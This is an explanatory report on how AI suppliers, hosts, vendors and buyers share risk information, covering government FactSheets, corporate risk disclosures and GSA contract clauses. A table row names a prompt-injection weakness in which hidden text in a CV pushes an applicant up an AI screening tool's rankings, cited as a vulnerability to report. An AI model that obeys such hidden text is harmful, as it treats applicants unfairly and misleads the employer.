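# Sharing risk and safety information across the AI supply chain, and what regulatory pauses do to it

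## Who builds an AI product, what each firm knows, and what a regulatory pause is

An AI supply chain is the set of firms whose work goes into one AI product, from those that gather data and train models to the organisation that uses the finished system. EU texts call it the "value chain". Few firms now build an AI product alone. Most start from a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude, which other companies can adapt to many uses, and add data, instructions, software and hosting from several suppliers. Knowledge of the product's risks is therefore spread across these firms. For example, the firm that trained the model has test results that the user never sees, and it never hears about some failures that occur in use. Governments in the European Union and the United States have written rules requiring firms to share some of this knowledge, and have then delayed, blocked or withdrawn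 some of those rules.

A firm is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the firm that receives it is "downstream". Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used roughly this definition in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, where they tried to map the whole network. They began with 36 large model makers, collected more than 13,000 public documents, and used a language model to pick out every tie between two organisations. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations. "Chain" is a simplification, since many firms are upstream of one partner and downstream of another, and some ties form loops. The map leaves out private deals, and it shows which organisations do business with each other but not what they tell each other about risk.

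### One product, four firms

An employer with four hundred applications for one job might buy a CV-screening tool from a software vendor to get a ranked shortlist. The vendor built the tool on a general-purpose model trained by another company, the developer. It uses that model through a cloud host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and charges for access.

The case is invented, but arrangements like it are common. For example, Microsoft advertises a recruitment assistant called Aglae that runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Real chains are often longer than the four firms in this case, but four are enough to show the problem. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) outlines a hiring tool that acts only after one component has read scanned pages, a second has extracted the text and a third has predicted the candidate's quality. *Mapping AI Policy*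 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven stages between the chip designer and the end user.

The developer knows which data it collected for the model, what it filtered out, which tests it ran and which of them went badly. It knows much less about where the model is used. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that companies selling AI as an online service may not know the settings in which their customers use it. The developer in the example may not know that its model is ranking job applicants.

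The host can tell which version of the model answered on a given day and when a new version replaced it, and it may hold the log of requests and answers. The developer may have none of this information. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer therefore sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts and outputs. Certain models are exceptions, because AWS's *Data retention* says that access to them requires a setting that lets Amazon keep usage data and share it with the developer. The same document says that a customer can also choose, by region, account or project, a setting under which Amazon keeps no prompts or outputs. So if an applicant complains about a ranking from last spring, whether the host has a record of it may depend on a setting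 the vendor chose when it opened the account.

Hosts do look at some of the traffic. Microsoft's *Data privacy* describes software and staff analysing prompts and outputs for harmful content and for signs that a customer is breaking the terms of use. Because these checks are designed to find misuse, they would probably miss a CV tool that quietly marks down older applicants.

The vendor knows what instructions it wrote for the model, what extra training it paid for, and what validation it did, such as comparing the tool's rankings with those of experienced recruiters. But it sees only some of the instructions the model receives, because every firm along the way can add a system prompt, a standing text that goes to the model ahead of each request. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on bias from such prompts that covers both deployers and end users, points out that each firm sees only its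 own contribution. If an instruction from further up the chain makes the model treat some group of applicants differently, the vendor sees at most the effect. The vendor can experiment by comparing models. A United Nations University prototype, described in UNU's *AI Assisted CV Screening*, reruns the same candidates on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Such a comparison can show that two models disagree about a candidate, but it reveals little about why.

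The employer is the last of the four. AI law calls it the "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It is a buyer while it is still choosing a product, and EU law calls the firm that puts a system on the market the "provider". The employer knows which jobs it uses the tool for, where it sets the cut-off score, whether anybody reads the CVs below that score, and who has complained. It is the only one of the four that sees the people the tool rejected.

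### What there is to tell, and in which direction

The information that these firms could exchange falls into six kinds. The entries below are illustrations from the CV tool.

| Kind of information | Example | Who usually knows first | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The vendor designed the tool for office jobs and English-language CVs | Developer for the model, vendor for the tool | Employer |
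| Test results | Accuracy of the rankings, broken down by sex and age | Developer for the model, vendor for the tool | Vendor, employer |
| Known limits | The tool misreads CVs with two columns | Vendor | Employer |
| Vulnerabilities | Hidden text in a CV can push the applicant up the list | Any firm, or an outside researcher | Whoever can repair it, then every user |
| Changes | A new model version replaces the one the vendor tested | Developer, host | Vendor, employer |
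| Incidents | The tool rejected every applicant with a career break | Employer | Vendor, then perhaps developer |

Most of the documents that firms write for one another go downstream. The best known is the model card, a short standard document on what a model is for, how its maker tested it and where it fails. Incident reports have to go upstream. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, argued that deployers need information from upstream to meet their own legal duties, and a channel for reporting problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. An incident report can also help other vendors. If the career-break fault comes from the model, their tools may share it, and only a firm upstream of all of them can warn them.

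*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) borrows a distinction between "push", where the holder sends information unasked, and "pull", where the party that needs the information requests it. Pull works when the vendor is investigating a complaint and knows what it is looking for. It doesn't help when the supplier updates a model without notice, because the vendor has no reason to ask. Push covers that case, but it requires the supplier to maintain a communication channel to every affected customer.

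An upstream update can break a downstream product, and Hopkins and colleagues add that the downstream firm may be unable to undo the effect by changing its own part. An update also makes the other information in the table out of date. If the vendor validated the model in March and the host moved to a new version in June, the employer holds a test report for a product it no longer uses.

### Why firms keep it back

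Suppliers withhold some information deliberately. Schnurr lists source code, internal documentation and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the things a supplier may protect as trade secrets. He notes that suppliers may regard even performance figures as sensitive, because rivals can read them too. Details of a vulnerability are as useful to an attacker as they are to the vendor.

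A developer or host with thousands of business customers could also spend a great deal of staff time on questionnaires, many of them speculative. Schnurr worries about a large number of such requests and wants limits on what a customer may demand. He also warns that suppliers may stop selling into sensitive fields if the duties look excessive. These worries are reasonable, but Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the firms that gave support or input to the series his paper belongs to, and firms like these would receive the requests.

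Liability also discourages disclosure. A vendor that writes down "the tool misreads CVs with two columns" helps the employer, but also creates evidence that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use in court. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), vendors to US cities voiced concern about the risks of disclosure. Large providers can protect themselves by contract in a way that small ones cannot. According to Cobbe and colleagues, they typically offer smaller customers a take-it-or-leave-it contract that disclaims responsibility for what happens through the use of their service. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how these problems accumulate across the supply chain, as each boundary between organisations adds its own proprietary limits and gaps in documentation and gives each side somebody else to blame.

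*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined filings to the US securities regulator, in which listed companies must name the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. It compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after each one. In half the cases, the company had never named that type of risk. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Filings covered the risk types behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but only 2% of harms to things like the information ecosystem or democratic processes. This is indirect evidence about supply chains, because the filings are meant for investors rather than customers, but it suggests that companies with a duty to disclose reveal what the duty covers and not much more.

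The remaining reason is that even a willing firm may not have the information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three explanations for why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the user: commercial confidentiality may prevent sharing, a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the combination of several firms' technologies and so appear only in use. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues, on the last point, that when each firm checks its own component, nobody checks the interactions that produce much of the harm. For example, the developer's model may be sound and the vendor's scoring rule sensible, but using them together may still lead to the rejection of applicants who write in a second language. Finding this problem requires somebody to test the whole tool, which a rule that only makes firms share what they know does not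 ensure.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a given firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with in turn. Past that, it may not know who is involved or what they do.

Hopkins and colleagues express the same idea as a graph, in which each component is a point with an arrow to whatever is built on it. A firm that knows everything up to *m* steps upstream of its own component cannot see interactions between components more than *m* steps away. In one of their examples, a dataset feeds two upstream components without the downstream firm's knowledge. In the same way, the CV tool's vendor might buy a separate scoring component, find that its scores agree with the general-purpose model's, and take the agreement as confirmation. If the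 same collection of old CVs went into both, the scores are not independent, and their agreement confirms less than the vendor thinks.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that a proper risk assessment requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it, and that in many chains no firm knows enough about both. They also doubt whether laws based on risk management suit these products at all. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), which focuses on testing, similarly argues that firms may be unable to predict how their changes will interact with other firms' changes, or to trace bad behaviour back to its source.

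To help firms see further along the supply chain, Cobbe and colleagues suggest identity and purpose checks on customers, like those banks carry out, and technical tracking of the data that flows between firms. They are less hopeful about documents such as model cards, which describe a single component, because the missing knowledge is about how the parts of the chain connect. Schnurr is more optimistic, and thinks each firm could collect what is needed from its direct supplier and pass it down, though this works only if every firm does so. Hopkins and colleagues give some reason for caution. They found that automated explanations of a model's decisions become less faithful as the chain gets longer and wider. Their result concerns explanations generated by software, not risk documents written by people, but those documents presumably also become less accurate when they are summarised repeatedly.

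### Postponing, forbidding, not enforcing and removing a rule

Suppose a legislature decides that the market will not close these gaps and passes a law requiring the vendor to give the employer the CV tool's test results, broken down by group, and the developer to give the vendor what it needs to produce them. A government that later has doubts about the law has four options.

A regulatory pause can postpone the date a law takes effect. When Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, Colorado had postponed its 2024 law on AI systems that make important decisions about people until at least June 2026. The vendor still has a date to prepare for, but may wonder whether it will move again.

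It can impose a moratorium, which is a temporary ban on making or enforcing a kind of law. This reaches further than postponement because it also stops laws that nobody has written yet. A vendor that expected ten states to demand test results no longer has reason to expect those demands during the ban.

A regulator can pause a law by announcing that it will not act on breaches. The law itself remains, so the vendor still has a legal duty, and that may matter because the employer's contract may require the vendor to obey all applicable law, and some laws let private people sue.

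Or it can remove the rule, which ends the duty with no set date for its return. What the vendor tells the employer then depends on what the employer can negotiate.

Postponement, moratorium and non-enforcement are all regulatory pauses, acts that stop a rule from applying for a time. In debates about AI, "pause" often means a halt to the training of new models, but a regulatory pause does not stop development. Removing a rule is not a pause, since the rule is not due to resume. Removal is still worth studying here because firms may already have been obeying the rule, which makes it possible to compare how they shared information with and without it. A postponed rule may never have applied to anyone, but the delay can change how firms prepare for it, including whether the vendor keeps asking the developer for test data and whether the developer keeps answering.

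Each case therefore raises the same two questions: who had to give what information to whom, and what changed when the rule took effect, was delayed or was removed? The text of the law normally answers the first. The second is harder to answer because firms exchange much of this information in private contracts, customer portals and emails, where outsiders can rarely measure how much sharing has stopped.

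## What vendors disclose voluntarily, measured on a US government questionnaire

Outsiders can seldom read what an AI vendor tells its customers. The AI FactSheet, a questionnaire that US state and local governments have given vendors since 2024, is an exception because many completed copies are public. No law requires vendors to fill it in or specifies what their answers must contain, so the answers give some idea of what vendors tell buyers voluntarily.

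The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies led by the city of San José, produced the FactSheet. According to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, city staff started the group in 2023 after vendors hesitated to answer questions about privacy and data use, and staff at other agencies reported the same trouble. More than 600 public-sector organisations have since joined. Vendors have a commercial reason to take part. The coalition runs a registry of AI products, and a vendor that signs up pledges to complete and maintain a FactSheet for each system it intends to sell to government.

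### The form and its forerunners

Standard documents about AI systems are older than the coalition. Researchers had already proposed model cards and datasheets for datasets when a group at IBM proposed FactSheets in 2019 as a supplier's declaration about an AI service. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an early edition of the form, credits IBM's project in a footnote as its main inspiration. IBM had developers in mind, whereas the coalition wrote for officials choosing a product.

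The current edition, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, has 23 open questions, each with an empty box beside it. Vendors have to explain how they trained the system and on what data, how they tested it, and how well it works ("What is your current level of performance on these metrics?"). Other questions cover bias, the conditions in which the system performs badly, and whether the agency may read any independent study of it. One question covers updates and whether a customer can stay on the old model when a new one arrives.

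FactSheets are harder to compare than the "nutrition facts" labels to which the GovAI Coalition likens them. Food labels use fixed units, but a vendor can enter any text in a FactSheet box and choose its own measure.

The early edition ends with an example from IBM that vendors could copy. In it, a fictitious company describes a program that classifies sounds. The company names its dataset, gives the share it held out for testing, and reports three performance scores. It also admits that most of the recordings are of voices and music and that it has not evaluated the bias this may cause. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* reprints the same example.

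### What 39 vendors wrote

For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Blaine Kuehnert, Nari Johnson, Ravit Dotan and Hoda Heidari collected 39 FactSheets, some public and some with restricted access, that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two members of the team scored the answers independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, on which 1 means minimal disclosure, 2 partial and 3 substantive. The scores measure how much a vendor revealed, and nobody on the team checked whether the answers were true. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten officials, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

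Vendors did best at describing their product's intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. Those 16 explained clearly what their tools do, such as helping staff process permits. Many vendors left the governance box blank, gave a broken link or wrote that their policies were still in progress.

On training data, 22 of the 39 vendors got the lowest score, ten got the middle score and seven got the top score. One of the 22 said it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. Those with the middle score had usually named the type of data but not its source. One vendor of permit-review software had used old project files from municipal permit departments but did not say which municipalities. That could matter to an agency in a desert city if the files came from places where buildings have basements and must bear snow.

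The answers about testing were worse. Twenty-one vendors gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate. (The paper's overview of the scores has 22 vendors at the lowest level for evaluation, while its detailed passage has 21.) According to an appendix, no answer about performance reached the top score, which required both the results and the method. The remaining 17 or 18 vendors therefore gave partial answers, typically a figure from an internal test that they did not describe. None had tested on a public dataset, as the fictitious company in the specimen had.

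Two vendors of chatbots for office staff show the range of answers. One wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". The other said it measures whether replies are correct and address the question, and reported "Current: 79.5% Target: 90%". A buyer can act on the second answer. About one reply in five fails the vendor's own standard, so staff will have to check the replies, and the agency can check in six months whether the figure has changed. But the vendor did not say who wrote the test questions, how many there were or who judged the replies, and the reviewers gave the answer a 2.

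Several vendors answered the performance question with a business benefit instead, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That is a legitimate selling point, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

All these vendors chose to join a disclosure scheme. Firms that did not join may well disclose less, but the study has no data on them.

### Why the answers are thin

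Public-records laws let anyone, including a vendor's competitors, request documents that a government agency holds. One vendor told the researchers that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Vendors were most protective of their prompts, fine-tuning and internal rules of thumb, which a small firm building on another company's model may regard as all it owns. Small firms without legal staff worried most about disclosure. A city has less freedom to promise secrecy than a private employer, which can offer a vendor a confidentiality agreement before asking sensitive questions.

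The coalition added to the exposure by making completed FactSheets public and searchable. The early edition warned vendors that their answers might be published. Some vendors welcomed this because they saw the registry as free advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". A firm that expects its next customer to read the form has an incentive to leave out the conditions in which its product fails.

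Trade secrecy explains some of the gaps better than others. A vendor can publish an accuracy figure and describe the test without revealing any prompts. A low figure would be embarrassing, but avoiding embarrassment is a different motive from protecting a trade secret. The sample included both public and restricted-access FactSheets. Comparing them would be one way to see how much publicity affects what vendors disclose, but the published scores combine the two groups.

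Vendors also said they lacked the information to answer. A firm that builds on GPT-4 through OpenAI's online service cannot see what data OpenAI trained it on or under what licences. Some vendors used the FactSheet to mark where their responsibility ended, and several suggested replacing the open text box with a list of common models to tick, since "everyone is using GPT". This is another example of the accountability horizon. It explains a good part of the missing information about training data, but much less of the missing test results, because a vendor can run its finished product on sample cases whatever model it is built on.

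Vendors also faced little pressure to do better. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete and leave each agency to judge the quality of the answers. Not every official wants technical detail ("I don't care about the programming," said a finance specialist in a small city), and those who do may not be able to use it. The FactSheet team supports the claim that agencies struggle to interpret vendors' documents by citing *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which draws on city employees' accounts of real AI purchases.

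### What a buyer would need besides the form

Kuehnert and his colleagues think a FactSheet is a good way to open a conversation, but they advise the coalition against certifying products on FactSheets alone, and governments against using them for technical evaluation. One official described a vendor that felt safe enough with the agency to give an imperfect answer, which the two then worked from. An agency can also follow up on a thin answer. One vendor wrote that it manages bias "by a mandatory human review process", and an agency can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. In TechBetter's *New research*, Dotan recommends judging a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start such an exchange.

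The interviews make this plausible but don't establish it, because the researchers did not track purchases to see whether later conversations produced the missing test results. Public-records law also covers follow-up emails, so a vendor that keeps a figure off the form for fear of competitors is unlikely to email it to the same agency. The vendor may give the figure over the phone, but then the agency has no written record of it when the product starts to behave differently.

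For a buyer, the most valuable addition is probably its own test. The employer with four hundred applications could run the CV tool on last year's applicants, compare the rankings with its recruiters' decisions, and check the results by sex and age. The vendor would have to give trial access but not reveal its methods, and the test would work even though neither firm knows what went into the underlying model. The FactSheet researchers also recommend pilots and independent audits. Some evidence suggests that published audits change products. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an outside audit made those gaps public. Testing takes time and skill, though, and a small city may have neither.

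A test also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. The fictitious company in the specimen updates its model annually, and a customer that does not want the new version has to stop using the product. A buyer needs to hear about updates in advance and repeat its tests afterwards. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) lists both among its recommended requirements for vendors, along with disclosure of known bias and a right to refuse updates that change the risk. A buyer can enforce these requirements only if they are in the contract.

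Other customers are another source of information, and the vendor does not control what they report. In an early plan for the GovAI Coalition registry, agencies would list the AI products they had used and review their experience, with both visible only to other agencies. Such reviews could reveal faults that appear only in use, such as a CV tool that rejects everyone with a career break.

A buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that US states make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts. Vendors would then complete the fact sheets, but their answers would improve only if the agency were willing to turn down a vendor that wrote only "high accuracy". The federal government has not gone that far. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that its December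 2025 purchasing memo still lets vendors evaluate themselves.

### What large companies tell the public and their investors

FactSheets come mostly from small firms. Eight of the nine vendor representatives in the interviews worked for firms with 50 employees or fewer. Two studies from late 2026 examined much bigger companies, which have lawyers and compliance departments.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They gathered 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 kinds of AI risk. Human reviewers checked the result for each company and each risk. The threshold was low because a company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant, not describe a response.

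Even so, 32% of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. For the top 1,000 the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Companies in the top 100 acknowledged discrimination most often, at 41%. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose models, 11 did so, but only two acknowledged that an AI system might act against the goals of its designers or users. Saeri and his colleagues compared the results with a survey of 272 experts and found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it.

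Of the top 100, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risk but rarely said which risk, so an outsider cannot tell whether the measure is adequate. An agency has much the same difficulty with "mandatory human review".

These figures cover only corporate reporting, so customers may know more. The team left out model cards and technical documentation, so a company that describes a model's faults only there would be counted as not disclosing them. The sample also excludes developers that aren't publicly traded, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), providers of general-purpose models increasingly share information privately instead of publishing it.

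Unlike voluntary disclosures, US securities filings are compulsory, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with AI incidents, starting from 18,229 filings by 328 companies and 9,001 incidents in three public databases. Language models sorted both by the same 24 kinds of risk, and people checked samples. The team kept the 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed both before and after.

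In half of the cases, the company never named the risk. In 845 others it named the risk both before and after the incident, and in 99 only afterwards, so an incident seldom prompted a company to add a risk to its list. When the risk was already listed, the next filing usually repeated the passage unchanged or altered it in ways unrelated to the incident. The matching was generous, because even a general sentence about the right kind of risk counted as naming it.

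Companies had named the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the AI system, but in 24% where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks peculiar to AI, and that providers can change a system without telling them. If so, poor communication between firms may be one reason investors hear so little from deployers. The study cannot confirm this, because it did not examine what providers had told deployers.

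Disclosure has improved, with the share of incidents whose risk the company never named falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. New EU and US rules on AI and online platforms arrived in those years, but ChatGPT was also released then, and disclosure of many kinds of risk rose together afterwards. The researchers interpret this as a sign that one shock affected them all, and do not attribute the improvement to any single rule.

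### Why none of this settles what a legal duty would do

None of the three studies examined a law that requires suppliers to inform their customers. FactSheets are voluntary, and no similar group of vendors answered the same questions under a legal duty. Securities filings are compulsory, but a fault in a CV tool that ruins an applicant's chances may be too small to matter to the shareholders of a company the size of Microsoft. *Unmitigated?* counts a risk as acknowledged if it appears in either a company's annual report, parts of which are required by law in some countries, or its ethics pages, which are voluntary.

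Evidence on disclosure from other fields is mixed. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of cybersecurity disclosures in the United States. Before 2011, the risks that companies disclosed had some connection with the breaches they later suffered. After the regulator issued guidance that year, companies disclosed cybersecurity risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the connection weakened.

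One difference may be that emissions have an agreed method of measurement, while a lawyer can write a paragraph about a cybersecurity risk without investigating it. Most FactSheet questions also call for a paragraph. Kuehnert and his colleagues suspect that their findings would apply to other schemes with open-ended questions, including compulsory ones, and suggest a comparison with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. That law specifies the calculation for a bias audit, an "impact ratio" that divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, so a vendor that has to publish the ratio cannot write "high accuracy" instead.

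To separate the effect of a legal duty from the effect of good questions, researchers would need to compare how the same kind of supplier answers the same questions with and without a legal requirement to answer. US hospital software comes close to allowing this comparison, because a federal rule required something like a model card and the government later moved to remove that requirement.

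## Contracts between AI vendors and buyers

A vendor can leave a box on a GovAI FactSheet empty without breaking a promise, but if the employer buying the CV tool writes the same question into the contract, the vendor must answer it and may be liable for failing to. A contract can also require the vendor to tell the employer if the model changes or something goes wrong after the sale. However, contracts often include secrecy terms and disclaimers, which can stop information from being shared.

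### Clauses that make a vendor share information

The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that much of the US government buys through, published a draft AI clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* in March 2026. The draft is no longer current, but it contains most of the terms a buyer might want and is a good example of how they work.

The GSA draft requires the contractor to hand over, on request, its performance figures, known biases and limitations, and test methods. A buyer can strengthen such a term by adding a warranty that the documents are accurate, which the draft lacks. The draft also covers only "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that has never compared its rankings across age groups would have no such results to hand over. The employer would do better to name the test it wants and require the vendor to run it.

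Under the draft, before changing a model, the contractor must make a reasonable effort to let the agency try the new version alongside the old one, for 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. An employer could use those 30 days to rerun last year's applicants through the new model. If a change materially increases bias or weakens safeguards, the contractor must report this within seven days of identifying the problem and describe how it evaluated the change. A vendor that never tests its updates may therefore never have anything to report.

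The draft also requires the contractor to give 30 days' notice before adding a supplier or materially changing one, so the buyer knows who else is in the chain.

Incident notices have the tightest deadline. Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, the contractor or its supplier must file a form with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and notify the contracting officer. The notice covers what happened, which data it may have affected, what the firm has done so far and when it expects to finish. Daily updates follow until the incident is resolved.

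The draft takes its definition of "incident" from a federal information-security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and breaches of security rules. A CV tool that rejects every applicant with a career break would probably not count as an incident. If the fault had been there from the start, the seven-day notice of harmful changes would not cover it either. The vendor could know about the fault and have no duty to disclose it until the agency asked for a list of known limitations. A buyer worried about unfair or wrong results therefore needs a definition of "incident" that includes them.

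The draft requires firms to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident that involves government data. The system must also record a summary of its intermediate steps, as well as which model handled a request and why. A record like this would help the employer work out whether a strange ranking came from a new model version.

The draft's test rights depend least on the vendor being candid. The government may run its own automated tests at any time on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must supply the tools to do so. Many contracts also let the buyer or an outside expert audit the vendor's records. The buyer can use an audit to check whether the vendor ran the tests it described, and its own tests to see how the product performs on the buyer's cases.

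The vendor makes all these promises, but companies further up the supply chain hold much of the knowledge. A flow-down clause addresses this by requiring a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. The GSA draft went further and made the contractor responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance. That gives the vendor a strong reason to demand information from the developer, but no power to obtain it if the developer refuses to sign.

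### Terms that stop information

Confidentiality clauses usually forbid each party from sharing what the other tells it in confidence. If the developer warns the vendor about a weakness under such a clause, the vendor may need permission before it can tell the employer. A short exception allowing the vendor to share safety information with its customers would solve this with little burden on either side.

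Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests. Lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose benchmark of database programs in the 1980s displeased Oracle. An employer bound by such a clause could discover that a CV-screening tool marks down women but be unable to publish the result for other employers to see.

Developers' standard terms also limit what a customer can rely on. In the versions that applied in 2025, OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service both supplied the service "as is", apart from a few stated warranties. An "as is" term means the seller makes no promise about quality, so a developer can report good test results in a model card without promising them to anyone. Both agreements also capped most liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A vendor that spends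 $2,000 a month on a model could recover at most $24,000 for most breaches, even if a concealed fault had cost it far more.

A liability cap's effect on disclosure is harder to predict than a secrecy term's. A low cap limits the damages a vendor faces for hiding a fault, but it also limits the claim the vendor could face after admitting one in writing. A buyer could encourage disclosure by accepting a cap for faults that the vendor reports promptly and refusing one for faults that it hides.

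Buyers also block information. The March draft barred the contractor from using government data, or feedback containing it, to improve its models for other customers. It also let the government keep its test results private. An agency that found the career-break fault could therefore fix its own problem without the vendor's other customers learning of it. There are good reasons to protect government data, but a buyer that wants warnings from other people's incidents has to allow some information about its own incidents to be used.

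### How 72 hours becomes nine days

Suppose the CV tool's developer discovers at noon on the 1st of the month that an update makes the model rank older applicants lower. Notice passes from the developer to the host, from the host to the vendor, and from the vendor to the employer. Each contract gives the notifying firm 72 hours from when it learns of the problem.

If each firm uses all its time, the host hears at noon on the 4th, the vendor on the 7th and the employer on the 10th. The news takes nine days (3 × 72 hours) to reach the employer, and nobody has broken a contract. By then the employer may have rejected hundreds of people on the basis of faulty rankings. A fourth link would bring the total to twelve days.

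A direct notice duty would require the developer to tell every affected buyer itself within 72 hours, so the warning would reach the employer by the 4th. Giving each of the three firms in the chain 24 hours to pass the warning on allows the same total time, but relies on all three being prompt instead of one. However, direct notice fails if the developer doesn't know the employer exists, which may be the case. The vendor could register its customers' contact details with the developer, though it may be reluctant to show its customer list to a company that could sell to those customers directly. A public notice page needs no customer list, but it also informs attackers, so it is better suited to warnings about a biased ranking than about an unrepaired security hole.

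The parties can instead change when the notification period starts. The GSA draft required "the Contractor or Service Provider" to notify the agency within 72 hours of discovery, and its definition of a service provider included firms that supply an AI system only indirectly. On one reading, discovery by the developer would start the 72 hours for everyone. But the developer had not signed the contract, and the draft did not specify whether a contractor would be late if its supplier told it only after the 72 hours had passed. A vendor facing that risk would want much shorter deadlines for its own suppliers.

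Reports going upstream face the same delays. If the employer finds the fault first, its report can take nine days to reach the developer, and the developer's warning can take another nine to reach an employer at the end of a similar chain. The total is eighteen days if every contract requires buyers to report faults to their vendors, but a contract written to protect the buyer may not require this.

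### The GSA clause from draft to use

GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, went through two drafts before the agency adopted it. The March draft covered AI in general, but later versions cover only large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how the June draft differed from the March draft, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports the changes in the final text.

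| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | An LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | The government is buying the AI; a contractor's internal tools are normally exempt |
| Suppliers it covers | Any firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider, each with its own flow-down clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
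| Contractor's duty towards them | Responsible for their compliance | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" to vet them; still responsible for carrying out the clause |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, and owed only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The liability in the last row is narrow. On a $400,000 order, the final version would cap the contractor's liability for the cost of taking the system out of service at $100,000. In the March draft, this liability arose only if the contractor failed to follow a list of "unbiased AI principles", which required truthful and politically neutral answers, and not if it gave late notice of an incident. Other remedies for breach of a federal contract remain, but this capped liability gives a contractor little reason to report faults.

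The 72-hour deadline changed less at first. The June draft's main requirements included 72-hour incident notification, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news. The final clause gives contractors 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This is a different trigger, because a product can fail badly without anyone violating a contract. The seven-day notice of harmful model changes also remained.

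Industry objected most to the flow-down clauses. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that the June draft extended to firms that might not be party to the main contract. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download. The objection is sound, because such a developer may have no contract with the vendor that uses its model, so the vendor cannot bind it with a clause. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

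In the June draft, GSA had already conceded that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. In the final version, it dropped the four roles and tied the flow-down to government data. Nvidia had argued in its comments that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting data but works less well for information about risk. A developer whose model runs on Amazon's Bedrock normally cannot see customers' prompts there, so it might never handle government data. The flow-down might then not apply to it, even though it ran the original tests and knows what changed in the latest version. The contractor would still have to notify the government of a harmful change, but might have to detect the change itself.

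Civil-society groups worried instead that officials could use the "unbiased AI principles" to put political pressure on vendors. GSA removed most of this language. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a significant improvement but warned that an administration could still read the remaining terms broadly. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) points out that contractors must still supply, on request, test methods tied to the principles, though the clause no longer lists those principles. Contractors would therefore have to guess what to test for.

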